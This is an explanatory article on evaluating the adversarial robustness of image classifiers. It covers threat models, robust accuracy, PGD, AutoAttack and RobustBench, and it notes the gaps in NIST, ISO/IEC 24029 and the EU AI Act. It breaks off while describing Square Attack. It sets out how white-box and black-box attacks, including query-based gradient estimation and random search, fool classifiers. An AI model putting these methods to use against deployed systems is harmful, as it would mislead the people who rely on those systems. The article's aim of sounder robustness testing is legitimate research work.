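# Black-box adversarial attacks that standard robustness evaluations miss

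## What does a robustness test measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within set limits, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it while its true label stays the same. Most research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes a confidence score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. Small changes to the pixels can change that answer. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made Inception v3, a large image classifier, fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no viewer could notice. The US standards body NIST (2025) classes such attacks as evasion because they target a trained model in use, whereas poisoning attacks corrupt a model's training.

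Researchers measure a model's robustness by running an attack on each image in a test set and reporting the share of images that the model still gets right. Most of these attacks are white-box, meaning they use the model's internals. Occasionally a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs or a substitute model, breaks images that the white-box test had counted as safe. The reported percentage covers only the attacks that were run, so an image counted as safe may still be vulnerable to a different one. This makes it much less surprising that an attacker who knows less about the model can succeed where a white-box attack failed.

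### The threat model

A claim that a model is robust is empty without a threat model, which specifies what the model is robust against. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An unrestricted attacker could flip bits in the model's weights, or replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog.

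An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer counts as success, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. Untargeted attacks are easier in theory, so a defender who claims to withstand them is making a stronger claim. Some defenders care mainly about one kind of error. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about the reverse.

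Robustness tests on images usually define the attacker's capabilities by a perturbation budget, ε, and a norm that measures how much of the budget a change uses. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to run from 0 to 1.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every one of the 3,072 values up or down by as much as 8 of its 255 brightness steps.
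- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them, take the root. The usual budget here is 0.5. An attacker can spend it on one value, moving it across half the scale, or spread it evenly and move everything by a little over two brightness steps.
- The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that differ, however large the difference. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three values has changed.

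A change that fits the budget in one norm can exceed the budget in another. Changing one value by 0.5 is within the ℓ2 budget above but far exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Changing every value by 8/255 is within the ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack on a published defence stay within the threat model its designers stated. Adversarial examples under a different norm may be useful for understanding the system, but they do not refute the designers' robustness claim.

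All of these budgets stand in for the condition that the true label stays the same, which nobody can write down exactly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses thresholds that earlier researchers chose with this condition in mind. The condition fails if ε is too large. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited", but defend them on the grounds that a model that fails under such simple restrictions will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

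Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, its weights and the details of any defence. From these the attacker can compute gradients, which measure how the model's error would change if each pixel value changed slightly. A score-based attacker can only submit images and read the model's confidence scores. A label-only attacker sees only the winning label for each image. A transfer attacker builds adversarial examples on a surrogate, a substitute model that the attacker fully controls, and then tries them on the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes.

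*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses this fourfold division and adds that score-based and label-only attackers work under a query budget, a limit on how often they may ask the target for an output. Label-only attacks are also called "decision-based", after *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which argues for studying them because deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of black-box attacks, includes transfer attacks, as most writers do, but mentions a survey that puts them in a separate category.

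### Robust accuracy

Once the goal and the allowed changes are fixed, the quantity of interest has an exact definition. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For n inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ and a classifier f,

robust accuracy = (1/n) · #{ i : f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

This standard is strict because an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change. A single change that fools the model excludes the image, even if all the others are harmless. An image that the model gets wrong unchanged is also excluded, since making no change is one of the allowed options.

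Robust accuracy differs from attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which an attack changes the model's answer as intended. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack* that the two add up to 100% if the model makes no mistakes on unchanged inputs. Otherwise, they may not. For example, if a model classifies 90% of ordinary images correctly and an attack succeeds on half of those, the attack success rate is 50% but robust accuracy is at most 45%.

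Nobody can compute exact robust accuracy by trying every allowed image. Within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which makes roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ images to check for one photograph. Random sampling works well for averages, but it doesn't help much here because robust accuracy concerns the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. There is probably no efficient method that always works, either. Croce and colleagues point out that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so every known general method can become impractically slow as the problem grows.

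So testers search for a change that makes the model misclassify the image. If they find one, they have shown that the model is not robust on that image. If they don't, either no such change exists or the search was not good enough, and they can't tell which from the result alone. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry from the defender's side, where one working attack is enough to break a defence but the defender has to show that no attack can work. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the true value may be lower.

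A robustness test can greatly underestimate a model's vulnerability. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) distinguish a model's true adversarial risk, its expected loss under the worst allowed changes to its inputs, from the risk that a particular attack exposes. They call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. One defence they examined cleaned up images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, before classifying them. Its accuracy was 75% in its original evaluation but fell to 0% under their stronger attack.

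Published papers seldom distinguish the two quantities in their wording. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for instance, defines robust accuracy as the percentage of test samples classified correctly under attack, and then names the attacks. This shorthand is normal and harmless as long as the reader remembers that the number depends on both the model and the attacks.

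### How good is the search?

The basic white-box search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the version from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the program starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget. It then tries to raise the model's loss, a number that grows as the model puts less confidence in the correct label. (It is called descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) At each step the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that increases the loss. If a value is now more than ε from its value in the original image, the program moves it back to the limit; this is the projection. For an ℓ∞ budget the step is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where L is the loss,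 θ the model's weights, y the correct label and Π the projection. The program repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps, and if the model's label has not changed, it may start again from another random point.

PGD follows the gradient to increase a model's loss, so it can stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist that such attacks would struggle to find. The conjecture was reasonable on that evidence, but PGD as commonly run proved less reliable. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced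 overestimates of robustness to two of its usual settings, the fixed step size and the choice of loss function.

For small networks, a complete verifier can check whether the search missed an adversarial example. It encodes the network and the budget as one large optimisation problem and solves it exactly, which gives every image either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. An appendix to *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) shows a handwritten "eight" for which PGD found no adversarial example with 200 steps and 10 random restarts. The exact solver found a change within the same budget that caused the model to classify the image as a "two".

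*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computed exact robust accuracy on whole test sets of handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, one network still classified 60.78% of the images correctly under PGD, but its exact robust accuracy was 51.02%. PGD, a strong white-box attack, had overstated the robustness of a small network by almost ten percentage points. The error grew with the budget, and for a network of the same design at a budget of 0.1 it was only about a quarter of a point.

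Tests have also underestimated the same network's robustness. Faster, incomplete verifiers prove robustness for some images and leave others undecided, so they give only a lower bound on the share of images that are robust. The best earlier one had certified only 37.51% of the images. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) attributes such low figures to verifiers that use loose approximations and so fail to certify some robust images, which means the score depends on the verifier as well as the model.

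Exact robustness is still slow to compute. Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight processors for a network with fewer than 5,000 units, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) still lists heavy computation as the drawback of complete methods. For the large classifiers that people want to compare, an upper bound from attacks is usually the tightest figure available.

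### White-box access contains black-box access

Robust accuracy is defined in terms of the model, the labels and the allowed changes, not what the attacker knows. Knowledge affects how easily an attacker finds a picture the model misclassifies, but not whether one exists. A white-box attacker can submit any picture a black-box attacker can, given the same allowed changes.

A white-box attacker can also use black-box methods. An attacker who has the weights can run the model on their own computer, ignore the gradients, and use only the scores or labels, with no limit on queries. They can also build a surrogate model and transfer examples from it. Athalye and colleagues therefore call the black-box threat model a strict subset of the white-box one. The best possible white-box attack breaks every image that any black-box attack can break, so its bound on robustness is at least as strong.

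A white-box test runs a particular program with a particular loss function, step size and number of steps, not the best possible white-box attack. PGD has access to everything a label-only attacker could see but uses little of it, because it follows the gradient. Carlini and colleagues write that a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, which is true if the evaluation is ideal. They clearly don't trust real evaluations to be ideal, since the same guide tells testers to run gradient-free attacks too and to look closely at any image on which these succeed and the gradient-based ones fail.

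Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, and testers run one white-box attack and one black-box attack on each image under the same budget.

| Attack | Pictures broken | Success rate | Upper bound on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% | 60% |
| Black-box | 3, 4, 5 | 30% | 70% |
| Either one | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% | 50% |

The black-box attack has a lower success rate than the white-box attack, 30% compared with 40%, so a tester who reported only the strongest attack would leave it out and publish a bound of 60%. But the black-box attack broke picture 5, which the white-box attack did not break, and that lowers the bound to 50%. The success rates alone don't determine the bound, because it also depends on how many pictures both attacks break. With the same rates, the black-box attack might have broken three pictures that the white-box attack also broke,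 for a bound of 60%, or three that it did not, for a bound of 30%.

Carlini and colleagues ask testers to combine attacks image by image and to count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. AutoAttack, the standard test, does this by running each later attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Keeping the results for individual images is also useful because an average hides where a model is weakest. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 90% score at a budget of 4/255, which gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack.

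The 50% is only an upper bound, and a third attack might lower it again. Picture 5 had an adversarial version within the budget that the first attack, the white-box program, could have submitted but did not find. The cause could simply be too few steps or a badly chosen step size, or it could be gradient masking, where the model's gradients do not lead to the adversarial examples that exist.

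## What do the existing evaluation standards test, and what do they leave out?

Researchers who publish a robust image classifier usually test it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein released in 2020, and compare the result with the scores on the RobustBench leaderboard. Three of the attacks are white-box, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a score-based black-box attack. AutoAttack includes no label-only or transfer attacks.

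Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues could evaluate their defences poorly. They blamed the lack of a protocol that works without adjusting the attack to each new defence, so they designed AutoAttack to use the same settings for every model. They proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence and said that it was not the ultimate attack.

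### The four attacks

The first attack is APGD, short for Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With a fixed step size, the loss tends to stop rising after a few iterations, so a longer run gains little. APGD starts with large steps to explore widely, then shrinks them to refine the most promising candidate. The first steps are twice the budget ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range of a pixel value in one move. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last check, unless it already halved the step size at that check. After each halving, it continues from the best point it has found.

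This first attack uses APGD to increase the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. When the probability of the correct class is very close to 1, the gradient of the loss is very close to zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing the classifier's predictions, because the ranking of the classes stays the same. Croce and Hein confirmed on a published model that the scale of the logits alone can make PGD fail.

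The second attack runs APGD on a loss that they designed to avoid the problem, the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR. For an image x with correct label y and logits z, the basic form is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3),

where z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits. The bracket on top is the correct class's lead over its best rival, so the loss becomes positive only when the model misclassifies the image. If someone multiplies every logit by 100, the top and the bottom of the fraction both grow by a factor of 100 and the loss does not change. Adding a constant to every logit makes no difference either, since it cancels in both subtractions.

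For example, logits of 10, 8, 5 and 4, with the correct class first, give a loss of −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying all four logits by 100 leaves this loss unchanged but makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. With the original logits, the model gives the correct class a probability of about 87%. With the larger ones, the runner-up's probability is around 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers these programs usually use.

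AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2).

The denominator includes the fourth-highest logit, z_π4, to keep the loss from becoming constant. With the old denominator, the loss would equal −1 whenever y was the top-ranked class and t the third, so its gradient would be zero. The attack makes a separate 100-step run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

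Changing the loss mattered more than adjusting the step size. With the cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy across 43 models built to resist ℓ∞ attacks was 54.84% under the most reliable version of ordinary PGD and 54.00% under APGD, which adjusts the step size automatically. Switching APGD to the untargeted DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, whereas APGD searches for the highest loss within the budget. FAB succeeds if the change it finds fits the budget. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and one wrong class as flat and moves towards it. The original version needs gradients for all the classes at every step, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's thousand classes. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that handles one boundary at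 a time, again for nine wrong classes.

The last attack, Square Attack, is run once, with 5,000 queries, on each image that the other three attacks failed to break. It changes random square patches of the image and uses only the model's confidence scores to decide which changes to keep.

RayS, a label-only attack, has its own public leaderboard. Croce and colleagues, who built RobustBench, point out that the robust accuracies on it tend to be too high, even compared with those the defenders originally reported. RayS is therefore a weaker test than AutoAttack on average, so it is reasonable not to replace AutoAttack with it. But a label-only attack might still break a few of the images that survive all four of AutoAttack's component attacks.

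### The 2020 results

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer for the same image, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those. For the remaining deterministic model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Its designers had tested it using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computing than AutoAttack. All these defences were originally tested before AutoAttack existed, so the results are a poor guide to how wrong a newer paper is likely to be.

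A single attack can badly overestimate an individual model's robustness. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under APGD with targeted DLR. Both attacks used the same algorithm and had the same access to the model, so the difference came from the loss. Across all the models, targeted DLR was the most dependable component. It was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack on the same model, whereas the worst gap was 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

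Square Attack was the best of the four on some models. Against a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues, FAB broke no images, while targeted DLR reduced accuracy to 32.34% and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Square Attack also matched or beat every white-box component on all nine networks for handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. On one of these networks, accuracy was 99.10% under cross-entropy, 95.26% under FAB, 94.16% under targeted DLR and 90.86% under Square Attack. The black-box component therefore found adversarial examples that 100-step gradient attacks had missed on ordinary research models, including an adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues that many others had attacked before.

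On the most robust CIFAR-10 models, by contrast, Square Attack was weaker than targeted DLR. The best model in 2020 kept 66.63% accuracy under Square Attack and 59.54% under targeted DLR. All four attacks together reduced its accuracy to 59.53%, so the other three broke only one more of the 10,000 test images than targeted DLR did alone.

### What each component adds

In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured each component's contribution by enabling the attacks one after another. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models from published research. Three models were adversarially trained, and the fourth, a sparse network, relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. The table gives the attack success rates for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 without random starting points.

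| Model | Cross-entropy APGD | + targeted DLR | + FAB | + Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Sparse ResNet-18 (masked gradients) | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% |

Square Attack added nothing on the three adversarially trained models. On the fourth model, it added 10.9 points, and between 9.6 and 10.7 points in the other configurations tested. FAB never added more than one image in a thousand.

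Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two attacks are not worth the extra running time on models without masked gradients. On the WideResNet, they made the test more than four times as long. But a tester who follows this advice must already know that the model's gradients aren't masked, and a large gain from Square Attack is one of the clearest signs that they are. It seems better to treat Square Attack as a check on the other three attacks, one that usually finds nothing but occasionally makes a difference of ten points. The sample also had only 1,000 images, so an attack that breaks one extra image in 5,000 would most likely show no gain.

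### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on models that researchers submit. Its organisers assume a white-box attacker and fix the budgets in advance. They use the two usual budgets for CIFAR-10, the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and half that, 4/255, for ImageNet. Separate leaderboards rank models by average accuracy on a fixed set of images with common corruptions, which are distortions that can occur without an attacker.

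In 2021, Croce and colleagues listed several kinds of change outside the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms as candidates for future leaderboards, including changes to a few pixels and adversarial patches. Five years later, the four adversarial tracks that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from RobustBench were still limited to those two norms.

To enter, a model has to meet three conditions. Its gradients with respect to the input must generally not be zero, which rules out defences that round the input to a few levels. It must be deterministic, and it must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because gradients through such a loop are difficult or very slow to compute. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test handles them reliably. They chose to accept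 fewer models so that the scores would be trustworthy, and said they would lift the restrictions if better tests appeared.

RobustBench's entry conditions are sensible for a leaderboard, but they exclude many of the models on which a gradient attack is most likely to fail and a black-box attack to succeed. If the two kinds of attack rarely give different results on RobustBench, these exclusions are part of the reason.

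*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of the determinism rule. It reports that its defence has a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly above the best deterministic model on the leaderboard. The classifier starts from a random internal state, so Habibi and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack-rand, a variant for randomised models that averages the gradient over several runs, in this case 20. They ran Square Attack and transfer attacks separately, and they cite RobustBench scores only as context because the two protocols are not comparable. Caution is justified because when Croce and Hein applied an averaged version of AutoAttack to randomised defences in 2020, robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine results, and by more than ten points in seven.

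### Warnings and outside evaluations

RobustBench's software also checks for signs that AutoAttack may have failed. It prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images on the CIFAR-10 test set) compared with the white-box components. It prints other warnings if a model breaks one of the entry conditions.

The Xiao model prompted the rule. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, with the black-box component responsible for more than ten points of the drop. Because of that, Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack had exposed most of the original overestimate, but its figure was still more than twice the result of the rerun. In 2021 this was the only entry with the flag.

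A large gain from Square Attack is good evidence that the gradient attacks failed, but no gain may mean that they worked or that Square Attack failed as well. The flag would therefore not appear for a defence that happened to stop Square Attack in particular.

Outside evaluations are meant to cover such cases. Anyone can submit the result of a stronger attack, including an adaptive attack designed for one defence, and the leaderboard then shows the lowest known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack score. If nobody outside has evaluated an entry, the two figures are the same. On its website, RobustBench describes AutoAttack and outside evaluations as complementary, and it invites the latter partly out of concern that new defences might adapt to AutoAttack. However, adaptive attacks take a lot of skilled work, and Croce and colleagues observed that an earlier project that relied entirely on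 such submissions did not receive them often enough.

### The standings

Bunzel counted 186 robust models on the leaderboard's four tracks in July 2026. The top model on each track uses MeanSparse, a method that Amini and colleagues published in 2024.

| Track | Models | Leader's accuracy on unchanged images | Leader's robust accuracy | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 53.44% |
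| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 46.69% |

The best CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ track scored 66.56% when Croce and colleagues described the leaderboard in 2021, and the top score has since risen by almost nine points. The newest model on any track dates from 2024, so the leaderboard is a good record of adversarial training up to that year but is of little use for later work.

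Making a classifier robust still lowers its accuracy on unchanged images, which the robust score does not measure. The CIFAR-10 leader classifies 93.6% of these images correctly, while the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%.

### Is the budget too large?

The main published criticism of this setup concerns the perturbation budget. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large because a simple detector can spot the resulting images. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image down into coarse and fine patterns, then passes the strengths of these patterns to a random forest, a standard classifier. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector.

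On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the detector caught all its adversarial examples, while also raising some false alarms on clean images. Two older attacks that look for the smallest change sufficient to fool a network escaped detection more often, DeepFool 53% of the time and the attack by Carlini and Wagner 43%. A 2024 revision of the paper adds that people can also spot AutoAttack's changes.

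The experiment has two weaknesses as a criticism of RobustBench. First, Lorenz and colleagues attacked a network without any adversarial training. Tiny changes are enough to fool such a network, so an attack that uses its whole budget changes the input much more than necessary, which makes it easier to detect. Ordinary PGD did no better than AutoAttack against the same detector. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test with smaller budgets and still found AutoAttack's changes too strong, but they used the same kind of network. The models on the leaderboard are much harder to fool, and the results do not show how detectable a successful attack on one of them would be. Second, none of the attacks tried to avoid the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could use an adaptive attack that includes it in the search, and the detection rate might then be far lower.

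The aims also differ. Lorenz and colleagues ask whether an attack would work in practice against a system that screens its inputs, whereas robust accuracy is measured without such screening. A change can be visible without altering the true label, as when faint noise covers a picture of a frog.

They also argue that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones. With ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, 11% of AutoAttack's adversarial examples fooled the network and escaped the detector that looked only at the images. At 64 by 64 pixels, only 4.3% did. DeepFool's rate fell only from 53% to 48%. This is evidence that gradient attacks become easier to detect as images grow. The experiment did not compare robust models, so it does not show that models which rank high on CIFAR-10 rank low on large images, which would be a stronger objection to the leaderboard. RobustBench does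 have an ImageNet track with half the ℓ∞ budget, which partly answers the concern about resolution.

RobustBench defends its threat models on grounds other than detection. Croce and colleagues accept that robustness to small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. According to the RobustBench website, such robustness has also proved useful outside security, for example in transfer learning, where a model trained for one task is the starting point for another.

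*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of the properties of image classifiers, cites this criticism as one reason for measuring robustness with PGD and FGSM, a simpler attack that takes a single gradient step. The other reason is that AutoAttack pushes nearly every model without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which leaves little to compare. A weaker attack separates these models more, but it only measures their resistance to a weak attack, and their ranking may change under a stronger one. The study includes AutoAttack results for comparison.

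### NIST and ISO/IEC

Official documents are much less specific than AutoAttack. NIST's main text on the subject, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), names and classifies attacks to establish a common language for later standards and practice guides. It does not prescribe which attacks testers should run or what level of access they should assume, and it sets no pass mark.

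The three-part international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that gives background on existing methods, so it sets no requirement that a model could pass or fail. The European standards bodies CEN/CLC (2023) adopted Part 1 in December 2023.

Part 2, from ISO/IEC (2023), is a full standard and covers formal methods, which include the complete and incomplete verifiers described earlier. The user writes down a mathematical model of the network, states a property it should have, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. For example, the property might be that the network still classifies a particular picture of a car as a car after any rotation of up to five degrees. The standard acknowledges that such a proof covers only that picture. Since the method needs an exact description of the network,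 the tester must in effect have white-box access. The method doesn't involve running attacks, and the standard leaves the choice of property and budget to the user.

Part 3 covers statistical methods and comes closest to the tests in this field, but it is still a draft. ISO/IEC closed the vote on it on 28 April 2026, and the ISO page lists it as under development. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) has one short passage on measuring adversarial robustness. It suggests computing the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation and lists FGSM and PGD, both gradient-based, among the methods that "can be used". The passage names no black-box attack and does not require testers to run more than one method.

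The draft is stricter about thresholds. An organisation must choose its own before the assessment and justify it in its documentation, taking account of the task and context. If performance on adversarial examples or other abnormal inputs then drops by less than the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A company could run FGSM alone, see a small drop, and call its model robust under the standard, even if AutoAttack would have reduced its accuracy to zero. The text could still change before publication.

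### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. High-risk systems include those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products. The article explicitly mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to these inputs and to attacks on the training data.

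The article does not list attacks to test against, specify how much the attacker should know, or set a minimum score. It directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The technical detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

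The joint CEN and CENELEC committee responsible for these standards also collaborated on Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series. Neither that collaboration nor the European adoption of Part 1 makes either part a harmonised standard. The Act's first high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the harmonised standards were late. Without a harmonised standard, a provider has to decide which attacks to run and what result counts as appropriate, and then defend both choices to a regulator.

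## How can an attack work from confidence scores or labels alone?

A white-box attacker can use the gradient to work out how to change every pixel at once. A black-box attacker has to get similar guidance by submitting altered images and comparing the outputs. Confidence scores make this fairly easy, because they show whether a change has brought the image closer to a misclassification even when the label stays the same. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, describes two common score-based approaches, estimating the gradient and searching at random. Most small changes don't affect the label, so label-only attacks usually start from an image that the model already misclassifies.

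### Estimating the gradient from scores

The most direct method rebuilds the gradient one value at a time. The attacker raises a single pixel value by a small amount h, records the score, lowers the value by h instead, records the score again, and divides the difference by 2h:

∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where F is the score the attacker wants to change and eᵢ is a change to value i alone. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one estimate takes 6,144 queries. Running PGD for 100 steps this way would take 614,400 queries per image, compared with the 5,000 that AutoAttack allows Square Attack.

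Larger images require many more queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO* that a single gradient estimate for Inception v3, which takes 299 by 299 pixel colour images, needs 536,406 queries. Their attack therefore updates a small batch of values at a time, without first estimating the full gradient, and concentrates on the pixels that seem to matter most.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost by changing all the pixels together. They used natural evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to the image and averages the resulting score differences:

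g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

The vectors u₁ to uₙ are random directions, each with one normally distributed number per pixel value, and σ sets the size of the noise. If σ is small, the difference in square brackets is about 2σ times the slope of the score in direction uᵢ. Directions in which the score rises steeply get large positive weights, and those in which it falls get negative weights. The components perpendicular to the gradient cancel out over many directions, so the average approaches the true gradient.

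The estimate is poor when it uses few directions. With 50 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. But this estimate takes only 100 queries instead of 6,144, and a small step along it still tends to move the score the right way. The attacker therefore takes many inaccurate steps rather than using thousands of queries on each one.

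Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD with their gradient estimate instead of the true gradient. They attacked Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, and chose a random target class for each of 1,000 images. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate the gradient once, value by value.

Attackers can save more queries by using what they already know about gradients. *Prior Convictions* (2018) proves that standard least-squares estimation, which includes the best earlier attacks, is in a certain sense optimal for an attacker without such knowledge. It then improves on those attacks by using two facts. The gradient changes little from one step to the next, so the previous estimate is a good starting point, and the structure of images makes some gradients more likely than others. Using both improved success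 rates and query efficiency by a factor of two to six.

### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, a technique from the 1960s, instead of estimating a gradient. The attack tries a random change to the image and keeps it if the margin loss falls. This loss is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so the model misclassifies the image once the loss drops below zero.

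One iteration of the ℓ∞ version goes as follows:

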